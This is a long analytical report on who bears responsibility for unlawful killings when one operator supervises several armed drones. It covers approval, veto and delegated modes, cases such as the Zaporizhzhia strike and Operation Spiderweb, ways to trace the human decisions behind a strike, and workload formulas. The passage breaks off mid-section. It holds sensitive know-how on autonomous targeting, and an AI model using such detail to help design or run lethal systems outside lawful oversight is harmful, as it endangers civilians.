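# Responsibility for lethal decisions when one soldier supervises several unmanned combat units

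## How one soldier comes to supervise several armed machines

An unmanned combat vehicle is an armed aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with nobody aboard. Armed forces have used such vehicles for decades, usually with a remote crew operating each one. Several countries are now working towards having one soldier supervise a group of vehicles while software steers them and, in some designs, does much of the searching and aiming.

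If one of these vehicles kills people whom the law protects, it may be hard to determine who is responsible. The soldier at the screen may have approved the attack, missed the chance to stop it, or been watching another vehicle's camera feed. A superior ordered the mission and decided how many vehicles that soldier would supervise. Engineers wrote the software that selected the target, and officials accepted the system into service.

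In this report, a *unit* is one armed unmanned vehicle, in the air, on land or at sea. The *operator* is the soldier who supervises the units during the mission. The *commander* is the superior who orders the mission and assigns the operator and the units to it. The *ratio* is the number of units that one operator supervises.

Armies give one soldier several armed machines mainly because they are short of people. Most of the cheap, replaceable drones in Ukraine have one operator each, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence institute in London. Elsewhere, a single uncrewed system usually needs several people, and older types can need 150 to 200, including maintenance crews, remote pilots and targeting staff. An army that wants thousands of armed drones in action at once cannot staff them that way. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how Ukraine, which has fewer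 soldiers to draw on than Russia, is building autonomy into its drones and ground robots so that one operator can run several.

### The operator, and the people above and behind

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) gives one of the clearest public descriptions of the operator's work, though its drones carry cargo. It explains how a battalion at the front makes deliveries with groups of drones. The operator marks an area on a digital map, and software calculates routes for the whole group and prevents collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, whose signals an enemy can jam. A single map shows all the drones, with their routes, altitudes and voltage readings. The operator switches between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. If the drones carried weapons, the operator would have to decide in those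 minutes whether the object on the screen is a lawful target, and several drones might reach that stage together.

US planners want to move the operator further from the controls. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, opened a $100 million prize challenge for an "orchestrator", software that turns a person's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a whole fleet. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs a partner organisation in the project, asked for plain-language orders that state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The hope, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that month, is that a service member without special training could command the fleet.

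Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many*, which describes a US research system for three to six ground and air vehicles, gives a good example of such an order. The operator asks for a camera on the target, and the software works out that a vehicle must drive ten metres north-east and turn. This saves a great deal of work, but the operator then has to learn from the display how the software is carrying out the order. Donovan acknowledged this difficulty when he said that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

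The operator's commander sets the objective, area and time, and passes on the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when its soldiers may fire). Legal advisers tell commanders whether a planned attack would be lawful, but the commander decides whether to attack. A small drone team near the front seldom has a lawyer with it, so legal advice reaches its operator mostly through those rules and training.

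The operator relies on a larger, less visible group of people, who may work for different companies supplying the vehicle, the target recognition and the control software. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's technology would translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions in one Pentagon competition, but would not be used to operate the drones, integrate weapons or select targets. Even this narrow task can affect a strike, because a mistranslated limit on where to attack could reach every drone in the group.

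Officials then decide what to develop, buy and field. The Department of War's July 2026 memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, assigns one office to integrate all US unmanned and autonomous programmes. Other officials test the systems and review whether they are lawful. A US directive on autonomous weapons also requires senior approval for some designs.

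### Approval, veto and delegated modes

An operator supervising four units can have very different powers over an attack, depending on how the force has set up the system.

In *approval mode*, no unit attacks until a human approves that attack. The US drone LUCAS, a cheap attack aircraft, is expected to work this way when it flies in groups. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that Shield AI had won a contract to put its Hivemind software on LUCAS in a pilot programme. The company expects the drones to coordinate and manoeuvre without human intervention, while a single operator controls any decision to strike. Approval mode concerns only the attack, so a group can be highly autonomous in flight and still be in this mode.

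In *veto mode*, a unit announces an attack and carries it out unless a human stops it in time. The best-known example is the American Patriot air-defence system, whose crew can set it to engage incoming missiles automatically and then has only seconds to override it. If an operator supervising several units is too busy to respond to one of them, that unit attacks in veto mode but not in approval mode.

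In *delegated mode*, units select and attack targets within limits that humans set beforehand. Israel's Harpy, a design several decades old, is a simple example. Soldiers launch it towards an area, where it circles until it detects radar emissions that match its stored list, then dives onto the radar. People choose the area, the moment of launch and the contents of the list, but nobody decides on the particular attack.

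A system can also change from one mode to another during an operation. When jamming cuts the link to a unit in approval mode, the unit must either abandon the attack or continue within limits that someone set earlier, which amounts to delegated mode. Official descriptions do not always make clear which mode is meant. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March on a Pentagon solicitation for drone *swarms*, groups of units that coordinate their actions among themselves. Officials asked for "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm, automatic target recognition, and systems that remain under "meaningful human command". A manufacturer could propose approval mode or veto mode on those terms, and might argue for delegated mode as well.

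### Practice in December 2026

Published ratios of machines to supervisors can be misleading. A few come from combat, but many come from trials, plans or sales material, and writers often give the number of drones in the air as though one person had supervised them all. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones against Ukraine in a night. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary on a Ukrainian military news site, classes these raids as large salvos because the drones generally follow assigned routes and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets among themselves. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian air bases with 117 small drones. President Zelensky said a corresponding number of operators took part, or about one drone per operator.

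Ukraine uses coordinated groups of drones in combat. With Swarmer's Styx system, the operator defines the mission and the target area. The drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles, adjust their routes and react to losses without a separate command for every decision. This comes close to delegated mode, although a Styx group would still be in approval mode if a human had to confirm each strike. Militarnyi describes current deployments as tactical and mentions groups of three, eight or twenty-five systems. These group sizes equal the ratio of machines to operators only where one operator supervises the whole group.

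Mukhina reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, uses a single pilot for a raid by five bombers, but one press report is not enough to show that five is routine. The cargo flights are better documented as everyday practice, and the battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. However, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine does not give the ratio of drones to operators for these flights, and delivering cargo does not require anyone to judge a target.

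The United States has larger plans but less experience of this kind. Its air force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that two designs are in production and should begin to enter service around the end of the decade, and that the air force wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. F-22 fighter pilots will be the first to control them from the air. Proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and it is unclear how many the air force now expects one person to manage.

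On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the air force's acquisition office, warned a conference that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators, and that fully connected systems risked giving people more data than they could handle. He proposed making the choice of what to shoot faster and "a largely intuitive decision" for the person in the battle. That may be good interface design, but it is less certain whether a fast, intuitive response still amounts to a judgement about a target. Studies of operator workload are directly relevant to this question.

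On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the orchestrator programme, which is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles across several domains. The announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), includes no ratio of vehicles to operators. The department will publish the results only when the challenge ends.

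In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memorandum of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first operating capability. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass.

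Much higher numbers come from experiments. Roque's *DARPA hosting final drone swarm demo in November* describes a plan by the Pentagon's research agency for one operator to control more than 200 air and ground drones in a 2021 demonstration. That number was a target for a trial without live enemies or civilians. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports a claim by the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics, about its own product, that it has demonstrated control of multiple drones by one operator. Press reports credited the Israeli army with using a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, but they do not give a confirmed ratio of drones to operators. China has fought no war with such systems. Its state media and manufacturers have shown large groups of drones in flight, but this footage cannot establish how many attacks one person could properly judge.

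### The rules for an attack

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, permits killing in war but limits it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the rules on attacks most fully. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but the basic rules below bind them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states.

*Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Software may therefore correctly recognise a uniform and a rifle on someone it is unlawful to attack.

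*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test applies to what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, so the number of civilians actually killed, whether high or zero, does not prove whether the attack was lawful. There is no formula for weighing harm against advantage, and the result can change within a minute, for instance when a bus stops beside the target.

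*Precautions in attack* are duties of care for those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which include the number of units each operator supervises. A commander who gives one operator twenty units therefore helps to determine how much that operator can verify.

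### Kinds of responsibility

A breach of these rules is not always a crime, and a single strike can give rise to several kinds of responsibility.

*Criminal responsibility* falls on individuals. To convict, a court must find both a prohibited act or omission and the *mental element*, meaning the intention, knowledge or other state of mind that the crime requires. The armed force itself enforces *disciplinary responsibility*. It can reprimand soldiers or remove them from their posts for breaking orders or procedures, often without proof of a crime. Under *state responsibility*, a state answers for what its armed forces do and owes reparation for their violations, even if no individual is guilty. *Moral responsibility* is about whether a person deserves blame, whatever a court or a superior officer decides.

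Disciplinary, criminal, state and moral responsibility for the same deaths can differ in practice. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military took disciplinary or administrative action against 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that none of them had known they were striking a hospital. It also made condolence payments to families, but these were not an admission of legal liability by the state. Many people outside the US military thought the moral blame was much greater than the penalties reflected.

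Responsibility can also mean a duty to take care beforehand, rather than blame afterwards. Suppose an operator can properly judge the attacks of four units, but the commander assigns twenty. The commander has failed in this duty as soon as the mission begins, even if no unit fires. If a unit then kills a farmer whom its software has classed as a fighter, the commander's earlier failure is only part of deciding who deserves blame for the death, and the operator may have taken all the care that twenty units allowed.

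Some writers fear that cases like this will produce a *responsibility gap*, a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. This depends partly on arrangements made before the mission. If nobody was assigned to check that the operator could keep up, an investigator will have trouble holding anyone responsible for failing to check.

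## Finding the human decisions behind a strike

An investigator has to find out who decided what before anyone can say who is responsible for a wrongful death. When one operator supervises several units, the last human decision may have come seconds or days before the explosion, and the person who made it may never have seen the victim. The simplest method is to work backwards from the death and list every human choice that contributed to it. For each choice, the investigator records who made it, when they made it, and what information they had or could have obtained then.

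### The decision list

Recognition software gives each object a category and a confidence score, such as 0.8 out of 1 for "armoured vehicle". The *identification threshold* is the score at which the unit treats the object as a target. Lowering it makes the unit attack more things that are not targets but miss fewer that are, so somebody has to decide which mistake matters more.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | When | Information to establish |
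|---|---|---|---|
| Target category | Commander, from the categories that developers trained the software to recognise | During development, then again in mission planning | What else looks like this category to the software |
| Area and time limits | Commander and planning staff | Hours or days before launch | Who lives or works there, and how old that intelligence was |
| Ratio | Commander | When assigning the operator, and whenever units change hands | How many attacks might need attention at once |
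| Mode | Commander or operator, from the settings available | Before launch, and again if the link may fail | How long a veto window lasts, and how often links fail |
| Identification threshold | Developers set a default, which planners may be able to change | During development or planning | Error rates at that setting in similar terrain |
| Launch | Operator, on the commander's order | Minutes or hours before the attack | What had changed since planning |
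| Approval, or failure to veto | Operator | Seconds or minutes before the attack | The image, the alerts and the time left |

Each row should name the person who had the power to choose, who is not always whoever entered the setting. A failure to veto counts as a decision only if the operator received the warning, had a working control and had time to use it. Otherwise, the investigator should leave that row blank and look more closely at whoever chose the mode and the ratio.

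A strike in July 2026 suggests how much of this an investigator can recover from wreckage. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting, Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage believe that operators directed the drone to that particular station and that software selected the target in the last stretch of the flight. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

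So somebody chose the petrol station, and somebody chose propane tanks as a target category. Researchers examining a computing module from this type of drone found images of terrain and code that listed the target categories. The drones also lacked antennas for remote control, which suggests that nobody could have approved or vetoed the final attack. To identify whoever made these choices, an investigator would need Russian orders, witnesses or intercepted messages.

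The list narrows the inquiry even without names. On the Ukrainian account, the software steered towards the kind of object people had trained it to find, at a place people had picked, rather than mistaking a student for a soldier. The choice of a petrol station in a city therefore deserves more attention than the software's accuracy.

### One pilot for each drone

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases, should be a much easier case because it had about one operator for each drone, as Tyshchenko reported in *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia* (2025). The pilots gathered at a control point, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. They controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, which carried live video to the pilots and commands to the drones. If one of the drones had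 killed a civilian mechanic, an investigator with access to Ukrainian records could have asked which pilot was flying it and what that pilot could see.

Planners as well as pilots chose the targets. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how planners studied Soviet-era bombers in museums before the attack and picked out weak points, such as fuel tanks. Image-recognition software probably helped the pilots aim at these points, although there is no public confirmation that any drone completed a strike by itself. Zelensky and the head of the security service, Vasyl Maliuk, reportedly helped coordinate the strike as it happened.

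Each drone in the Spiderweb operation had its own pilot, but a drone could explode without its pilot's decision. According to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*, a drone that lost its signal switched to a pre-programmed flight path, and its warhead activated automatically at the target. Whoever had programmed the path made the last relevant decision in such a strike, so naming the pilot as the final decision-maker would be misleading.

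The operation also shows why the list needs a column for what each person knew. Ukraine reportedly hired Russian lorry drivers to park the hidden launchers near the bases without telling them what they were carrying. The attack depended on the drivers, but they did not know they were taking part in it. Maliuk said that even his own operatives each handled one sector and did not know about the others' work (Interfax-Ukraine, *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'*, 2025). Such secrecy is sensible in a covert operation, but it means that one person can make a harmful choice while a colleague knows the fact that would have prevented it.

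The attacker's own investigators could also reconstruct far more of an attack like this than anyone else. CSIS reports that the lorries blew up after the launch, probably by design, to keep the technology from the Russians. The video and the commands passed through the Ukrainian side.

### How a swarm reaches a decision

With a swarm, the investigator also has to know how the units' separate readings combine into one attack. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, describes three arrangements in *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an essay published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy.

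In some small groups, the drones attack only when every member reaches its own targeting threshold. Oktenli sees something close to this in Ukrainian drone teams early in the war, and considers this arrangement the easiest to trace because people explicitly confirmed each step and left a record. The evidence would be a series of confirmations, each with a person, a time and an image.

That holds only if people do the confirming. If software checks the thresholds, four units can identify the same target without any human having looked at it, and the human decision is how to set the thresholds. Agreement among units is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each unit wrongly accepts one civilian lorry in ten. If their errors were independent, all four would accept the same lorry only once in 10,000 cases. But units with the same software and a similar view tend to make the same mistake,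 so the real figure could be close to one in ten.

Even a human confirmation can be hard to interpret. In January 2026 the drone software company Auterion held a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator directed three drones against three targets. The operator "assigned objectives and authorized effects", and the drones then found their own way to the targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. In a real strike, an investigator would want to know whether the operator gave one authorisation or three, and whether the operator had seen each target first.

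Larger operations may succeed if enough drones get through, whatever happens to the rest. Oktenli thinks Ukraine is moving in this direction as software takes over more of the coordination. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes a small-scale example, Ukrainian squads whose drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when. People still choose the target set, area, group size and number of hits, but not which drone attacks which object. The evidence for that last step consists of messages between machines, and the attack will have destroyed some of those machines.

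Oktenli concludes that no single drone's conduct can show whether such an operation was lawful. This is true of the operation as a whole, but one drone that dives onto an ambulance is enough to start an inquiry. The investigator should then ask what the surplus drones were meant to do. A commander who sends forty drones to get ten hits has to decide what the other thirty will do once the targets are gone. Nordic Defence Sector reported that the Danish manufacturer Nordic Wing designs its Raptor strike drone to destroy itself in the air if it cannot find its target or loses its radio link for a long period. Another force might let such a drone look for another target. Either way, a person decided beforehand what the drone would do, and that decision may explain a death far from the original target.

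In the remaining arrangement, one lead unit decides and the others follow. Oktenli cites descriptions of Russian long-range strike packages, though there is little public evidence of how those drones coordinate. A test in California by the startup Scout AI is a clearer example. TechSpot reported that someone entered a single order into a large AI model, which planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and a drone. The drone then destroyed the target.

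The human choices here are the order and the limits that someone gave the lead unit. The order, the lead unit's plan and its instructions to the others can provide a compact record, if a copy survives. But every follower inherits the lead unit's mistakes. Oktenli's test is whether the person who set the lead unit's limits understood what the followers would do once committed. An operator who typed one sentence may have understood very little of this.

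### A Swedish drone chooses its target

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar report. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not intervene. Amir, in TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds that the drone relied on a map that a human had drawn.

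This is close to pure delegation. People decided where the drone could search and how it should rank targets, and the software selected which vehicle to hit. If the standby pilot could see the drone's selection and had time to stop it, not intervening was also a human decision. In combat under jamming there would be no such pilot, and the last human decision would be pressing the button.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the company's software ranks targets. It describes a demonstration at the same site but names a different airframe, so it may not describe the same flight. The software gives every detected object a weighted score, using criteria that people set for the mission, and the drone pursues the object with the highest score. If a better target appears, the drone can switch to it without human approval.

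A simple invented formula shows how much depends on those criteria. Suppose planners give a radar vehicle a value of 10 and a supply lorry a value of 4, and the software multiplies value by confidence. A lorry recognised with a confidence of 0.9 scores 3.6, while an object taken for a radar vehicle with a confidence of only 0.4 scores 4. The drone will attack the doubtful object unless the identification threshold excludes it. Whoever chose the values had a large part in that outcome, possibly without realising it.

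The system leaves useful evidence by storing the category, confidence and time of each detection and sending them to the ground station when a radio link is available. Without a link, it keeps the data on board, where they are of little use if the drone blows itself up before reconnecting. The map worked well as a safeguard partly because people could be kept off the test range, but a line drawn around a village would not separate civilians from fighters.

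### How much the design settles beforehand

Oktenli argues that a swarm's design determines, before the mission starts, where a human decision is required. He writes that a commander "cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required". If the designers provided no way to stop an attack, an investigator cannot blame the operator for failing to stop it.

The Swedish system suggests that the claim is too strong in other respects. Scaleout built it from separate modules so that a force can use it at different levels of autonomy, depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. The designers made the same drone able to search and return home or to search and attack, and somebody on the military side chooses between these options before each flight.

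Orders can also require a human decision that the weapon's design does not. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal. A Ukrainian crew might therefore have to approve an attack that its drone could carry out alone. If the crew let the drone proceed without approving the attack, an investigator who read only the technical manual would not notice that a required decision was missing.

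The software may change after delivery. Scaleout describes a method in which ground stations train their recognition models on images from their own battalions, then share the updates with every other station. One battalion's images of a new kind of camouflage could therefore change what another battalion's drones attack the following week.

Oktenli is right that designers decide which human decisions are possible, but settings, orders and updates determine which of those decisions people have to make on a given day. An investigator needs the particular unit's settings and software version at launch, and the orders in force at the time.

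### Shared screens and handovers

The last row of the list has so far covered only one operator. In practice, a small team may divide the work, with one soldier searching, another checking targets and a third handling launches. This can improve decisions, provided each soldier knows what the others rely on them to check.

In veto mode, shared screens can make it unclear who was responsible for stopping an attack. Suppose two operators can each stop any of eight units. An alert warns them that Unit 5 will attack in twelve seconds unless one of them stops it. Both see the alert, and each assumes that the other is dealing with it. The system's log will show that both were warned and neither responded, but it will not show whose job it was to respond unless the commander had assigned Unit 5 to one of them.

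Command software is likely to let even more officers see a strike as it develops. Janes reported in 2025 that the drone company Helsing was linking its mission software to a widely shared command system, with the aim of "less operators and more drones". Fewer people may then have the power to stop a strike, even as more can see it. An officer who can see a strike does not necessarily have a duty to act, so the investigator should record both who could see it and who had that duty.

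Operators also hand units to each other, and the word "confirm" can leave it unclear what happened. Nordic Wing's system passes an image and a position to the strike drone, which then locks onto that part of the picture. The company says a human is always involved: "You have a handover process where you confirm." The person could be confirming that the drone has the right image, or that the object in it is a lawful target, which takes much more knowledge to judge.

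The human decisions behind a strike are harder to trace when time passes between approval and attack. For example, one operator might approve an attack on a parked lorry at 14:02 and hand the unit to a colleague at 14:03. At 14:04 a bus stops beside the lorry. The first operator is no longer watching, and the second believes the decision has already been made. The approval was reasonable given what the first operator knew, but someone still had a duty to call off the attack when the bus arrived. Whether that duty fell to the second operator depends on what the handover included.

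Software can also hand over a mission to a person partway through. Janes reported that one operator oversaw ten drones in tests by the company MARSS, which hopes to run some missions without an operator until the drones find a target. An operator who joins at that point has missed the search and knows only what the software passes on.

Two countries can also share control of a strike. In 2021 the US Navy and the Royal Navy fired an American-made missile from a British unmanned boat in a joint demonstration, as Scott reported in *Switchblade 300 fired from USV*. In wartime, one navy might find the target and the other fire. Each could believe the other had checked for civilians, so an investigator would need records from both.

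### Decisions without an owner

Sometimes a row stays blank even when every record survives. Factory settings are a common cause. For example, the developers supply a threshold of 0.7, expecting each force to adjust it, but the force leaves it alone, assuming the developers chose it for a reason. The shared updates that Scaleout describes could have the same effect, since the soldiers who supplied the new images did not choose another battalion's targets, and that battalion may not know its software has changed.

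During a mission, the number of units per operator can rise to a level that nobody approved. Suppose a commander approves a ratio of four, and two operators supervise four units each. If one control station fails and the system automatically transfers its units to the other operator, that operator now supervises eight.

Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has argued that so many people contribute to these systems, from coders to commanders, that responsibility spreads too thinly to hold any one of them accountable. Oktenli, who cites him, adds that the evidence may be misleading, because an enemy could feed a swarm slightly false information for weeks and the logs would still look orderly. The operator's screen would then show a convincing target that was not there, and there might have been nobody assigned to check where the information came from.

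A blank row is still a finding because someone accepted the system with that default, allowed updates to arrive unchecked, or wrote the rule that transfers units when a station fails. The investigator should add that earlier choice to the list and ask the same questions about it: who made it, when, and whether that person could have foreseen that no one would make a decision about killing.

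## How many units one operator can judge properly

An operator who fails to stop an attack may have been careless or busy with another unit. An investigator can't tell which without knowing how many units one person can handle, and a commander needs the same figure before assigning units to an operator. Engineers have studied the question for more than twenty years, mostly with simulated robots. Their usual measure is *fan-out*, an estimate of how many vehicles one person can keep working acceptably.

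### The fan-out formula

Fan-out depends on two lengths of time. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a unit can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back to that level.

Suppose a unit can manage alone for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of the operator's attention. While it is working alone, the operator has 600 seconds for other units, which is enough to give ten of them 60 seconds each. With the first unit, that makes eleven. In general:

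FO = NT / IT + 1

This assumes that units need help one after another, in perfect order, and that the operator turns to each one immediately. In practice two units may need help at once, or the operator may not realise that one of them has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

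FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each unit waits 60 seconds before the operator gets to it, every problem lasts 120 seconds instead of 60. Fan-out falls from eleven to six, even though the units are just as capable and the operator works just as fast.

Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they ran before finishing or getting stuck. The results were much too high. Real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short tasks because they did not trust them with long ones.

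*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new formula that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out. A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the new formula's advantage in a different test setting. A force that relies on a manufacturer's autonomy figures will therefore probably assign too many units to each operator.

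### Problems the operator has not noticed

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them serving or trainee officers. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences, in one quieter and one busier half-hour session. The aircraft followed preplanned routes, which participants had to change when something unexpected happened.

The experiment compared four levels of automation, with three people at each:

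- The first gave participants a table of times and targets.
- The second showed the same information as a coloured timeline.
- The third added warnings about busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule.
- The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds, which is veto mode.

Waiting time reduced the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36% even in veto mode, and by up to 67% with other types of automation. Most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, happened because participants had not noticed a problem rather than because they were busy with another aircraft. Participants who received suggestions from the software struggled most in the busier session, because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

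These percentages come from only three people at each level, using software from before 2008, so they are unsuitable for planning today. Cummings and Mitchell warned against applying them to other tasks and said that even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit. Still, unnoticed problems are particularly serious in veto mode, because the log may look the same whether the operator saw the warning and accepted the attack or never saw the warning.

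In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how sudden changes in the number of units affect operators. They showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy, but when the number increased by eight, they did worse than people who had already been watching a group of the larger size. Some volunteers described feeling stressed or panicked.

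The task was artificial, since software could easily report a missing drone, and it tested only monitoring. But the result is relevant to the control-station failure described earlier, in which one operator receives a colleague's units. An operator who goes from eight units to sixteen in a second may cope less well than one who started with sixteen. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to name one manageable swarm size for every task.

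### A hundred vehicles and printed targets

The strongest evidence for very high ratios of units to operators comes from a field trial that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Two people, mostly taking turns, directed swarms of more than 100 air and ground vehicles, some of them virtual, through a mock town.

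The operator wore a virtual-reality headset and started a mission plan that the team had prepared. They could then order a group to search a building, for example, and let software choose suitable vehicles nearby. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, which an algorithm used to estimate the operator's workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours of work.

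*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites the trial for its 100 robots and its repeated overload. Half an hour of overload could matter a great deal if several units needed permission to fire, though it matters little if the worst result is a late search of an empty building.

There is also reason to think ordinary soldiers would find the work harder, since both participants had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Looking at images would be a large part of an armed operator's work, but the headset had no eye tracker, so the team could not measure visual workload and used average values from a model built for another task.

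Most importantly, the targets were printed tags, similar to large QR codes, on walls and boxes. A vehicle read the tag's number and looked it up in a table that listed it as a hostile, a non-combatant or something else. No one had to decide whether a man with a rifle was a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. The trial is good evidence that one expert can direct a hundred vehicles around a town, but it did not test whether that person could tell civilians from fighters.

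Civil aviation rules are much stricter. *GURU* notes that US rules do not let one person fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Those rules are meant for ordinary flying, which involves no lethal decisions.

### Keeping machines working and judging a killing

Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: finding the robot that needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. An operator who has to approve an attack must do all of this and also apply the rules of distinction and proportionality to what is on the screen.

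Better software widens the difference between how many units an operator can control and how many they can judge properly. Suppose a unit could fly, search and attack for ten hours before needing a minute of help. The basic formula would then give a fan-out of 601. But a person would still need as long as before to look at a house and consider who might be inside. In delegated mode, a very high ratio may mean that nobody is reviewing the targets.

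Judgement therefore needs its own measure. *Review load* is the share of an operator's time that careful target reviews would take:

Review load = N × t / T

The share of an operator's time needed for careful review is N × t / T, where N is the number of units, t is the number of seconds a careful review takes, and T is the average number of seconds between decisions for each unit. Suppose each unit finds a possible target every 20 minutes, so T is 1,200, and a careful review takes 90 seconds. With nine units, reviews take 9 × 90 / 1,200, or 67.5%, of the operator's time. With fourteen, they would take 105%, so the operator can no longer review every target carefully.

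If the only attention a unit needs is a target review, basic fan-out is the number of units at which review load reaches 100%. Fan-out is a poor number to plan for because it leaves the operator no free time, as would happen with eleven units in the first example.

Different people control the three quantities in the formula. The commander chooses N. The operator can reduce t by looking less carefully: if nine reviews take 45 seconds each instead of 90, the load halves. A comfortable workload in the log may therefore mean that the operator is hurrying reviews. The force should test difficult cases, such as a crowded courtyard, to establish how long a careful review takes before it looks at how long its operators actually spend.

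T depends on the enemy, the terrain and how quickly software finds targets. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of a human-led process that identifies a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that could produce fifty a day. After such an upgrade, an operator with the same nine units would have far more decisions to make, so the commander would need to check the ratio again.

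The formula also leaves out the delays that occur because targets do not arrive at even intervals. For any one unit in the nine-unit example, the other eight take up 60% of the operator's time, so if requests come at random, about six in ten will arrive while the operator is reviewing another. If all nine units find targets at once, perhaps because an enemy column has come into view, the last request waits 12 minutes before the operator looks at it.

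In approval mode, the force may lose a target because of this delay. In veto mode, the unit attacks when the time for a veto runs out. A 30-second window is too short for a 90-second review even if the operator supervises only one unit, so giving each operator fewer units cannot solve that problem.

### Why 70% is not a legal limit

Cummings and Mitchell cite older studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, an operator is busy just under 70% of the time with nine units and more than 70% with ten, which might seem to justify a legal maximum of nine.

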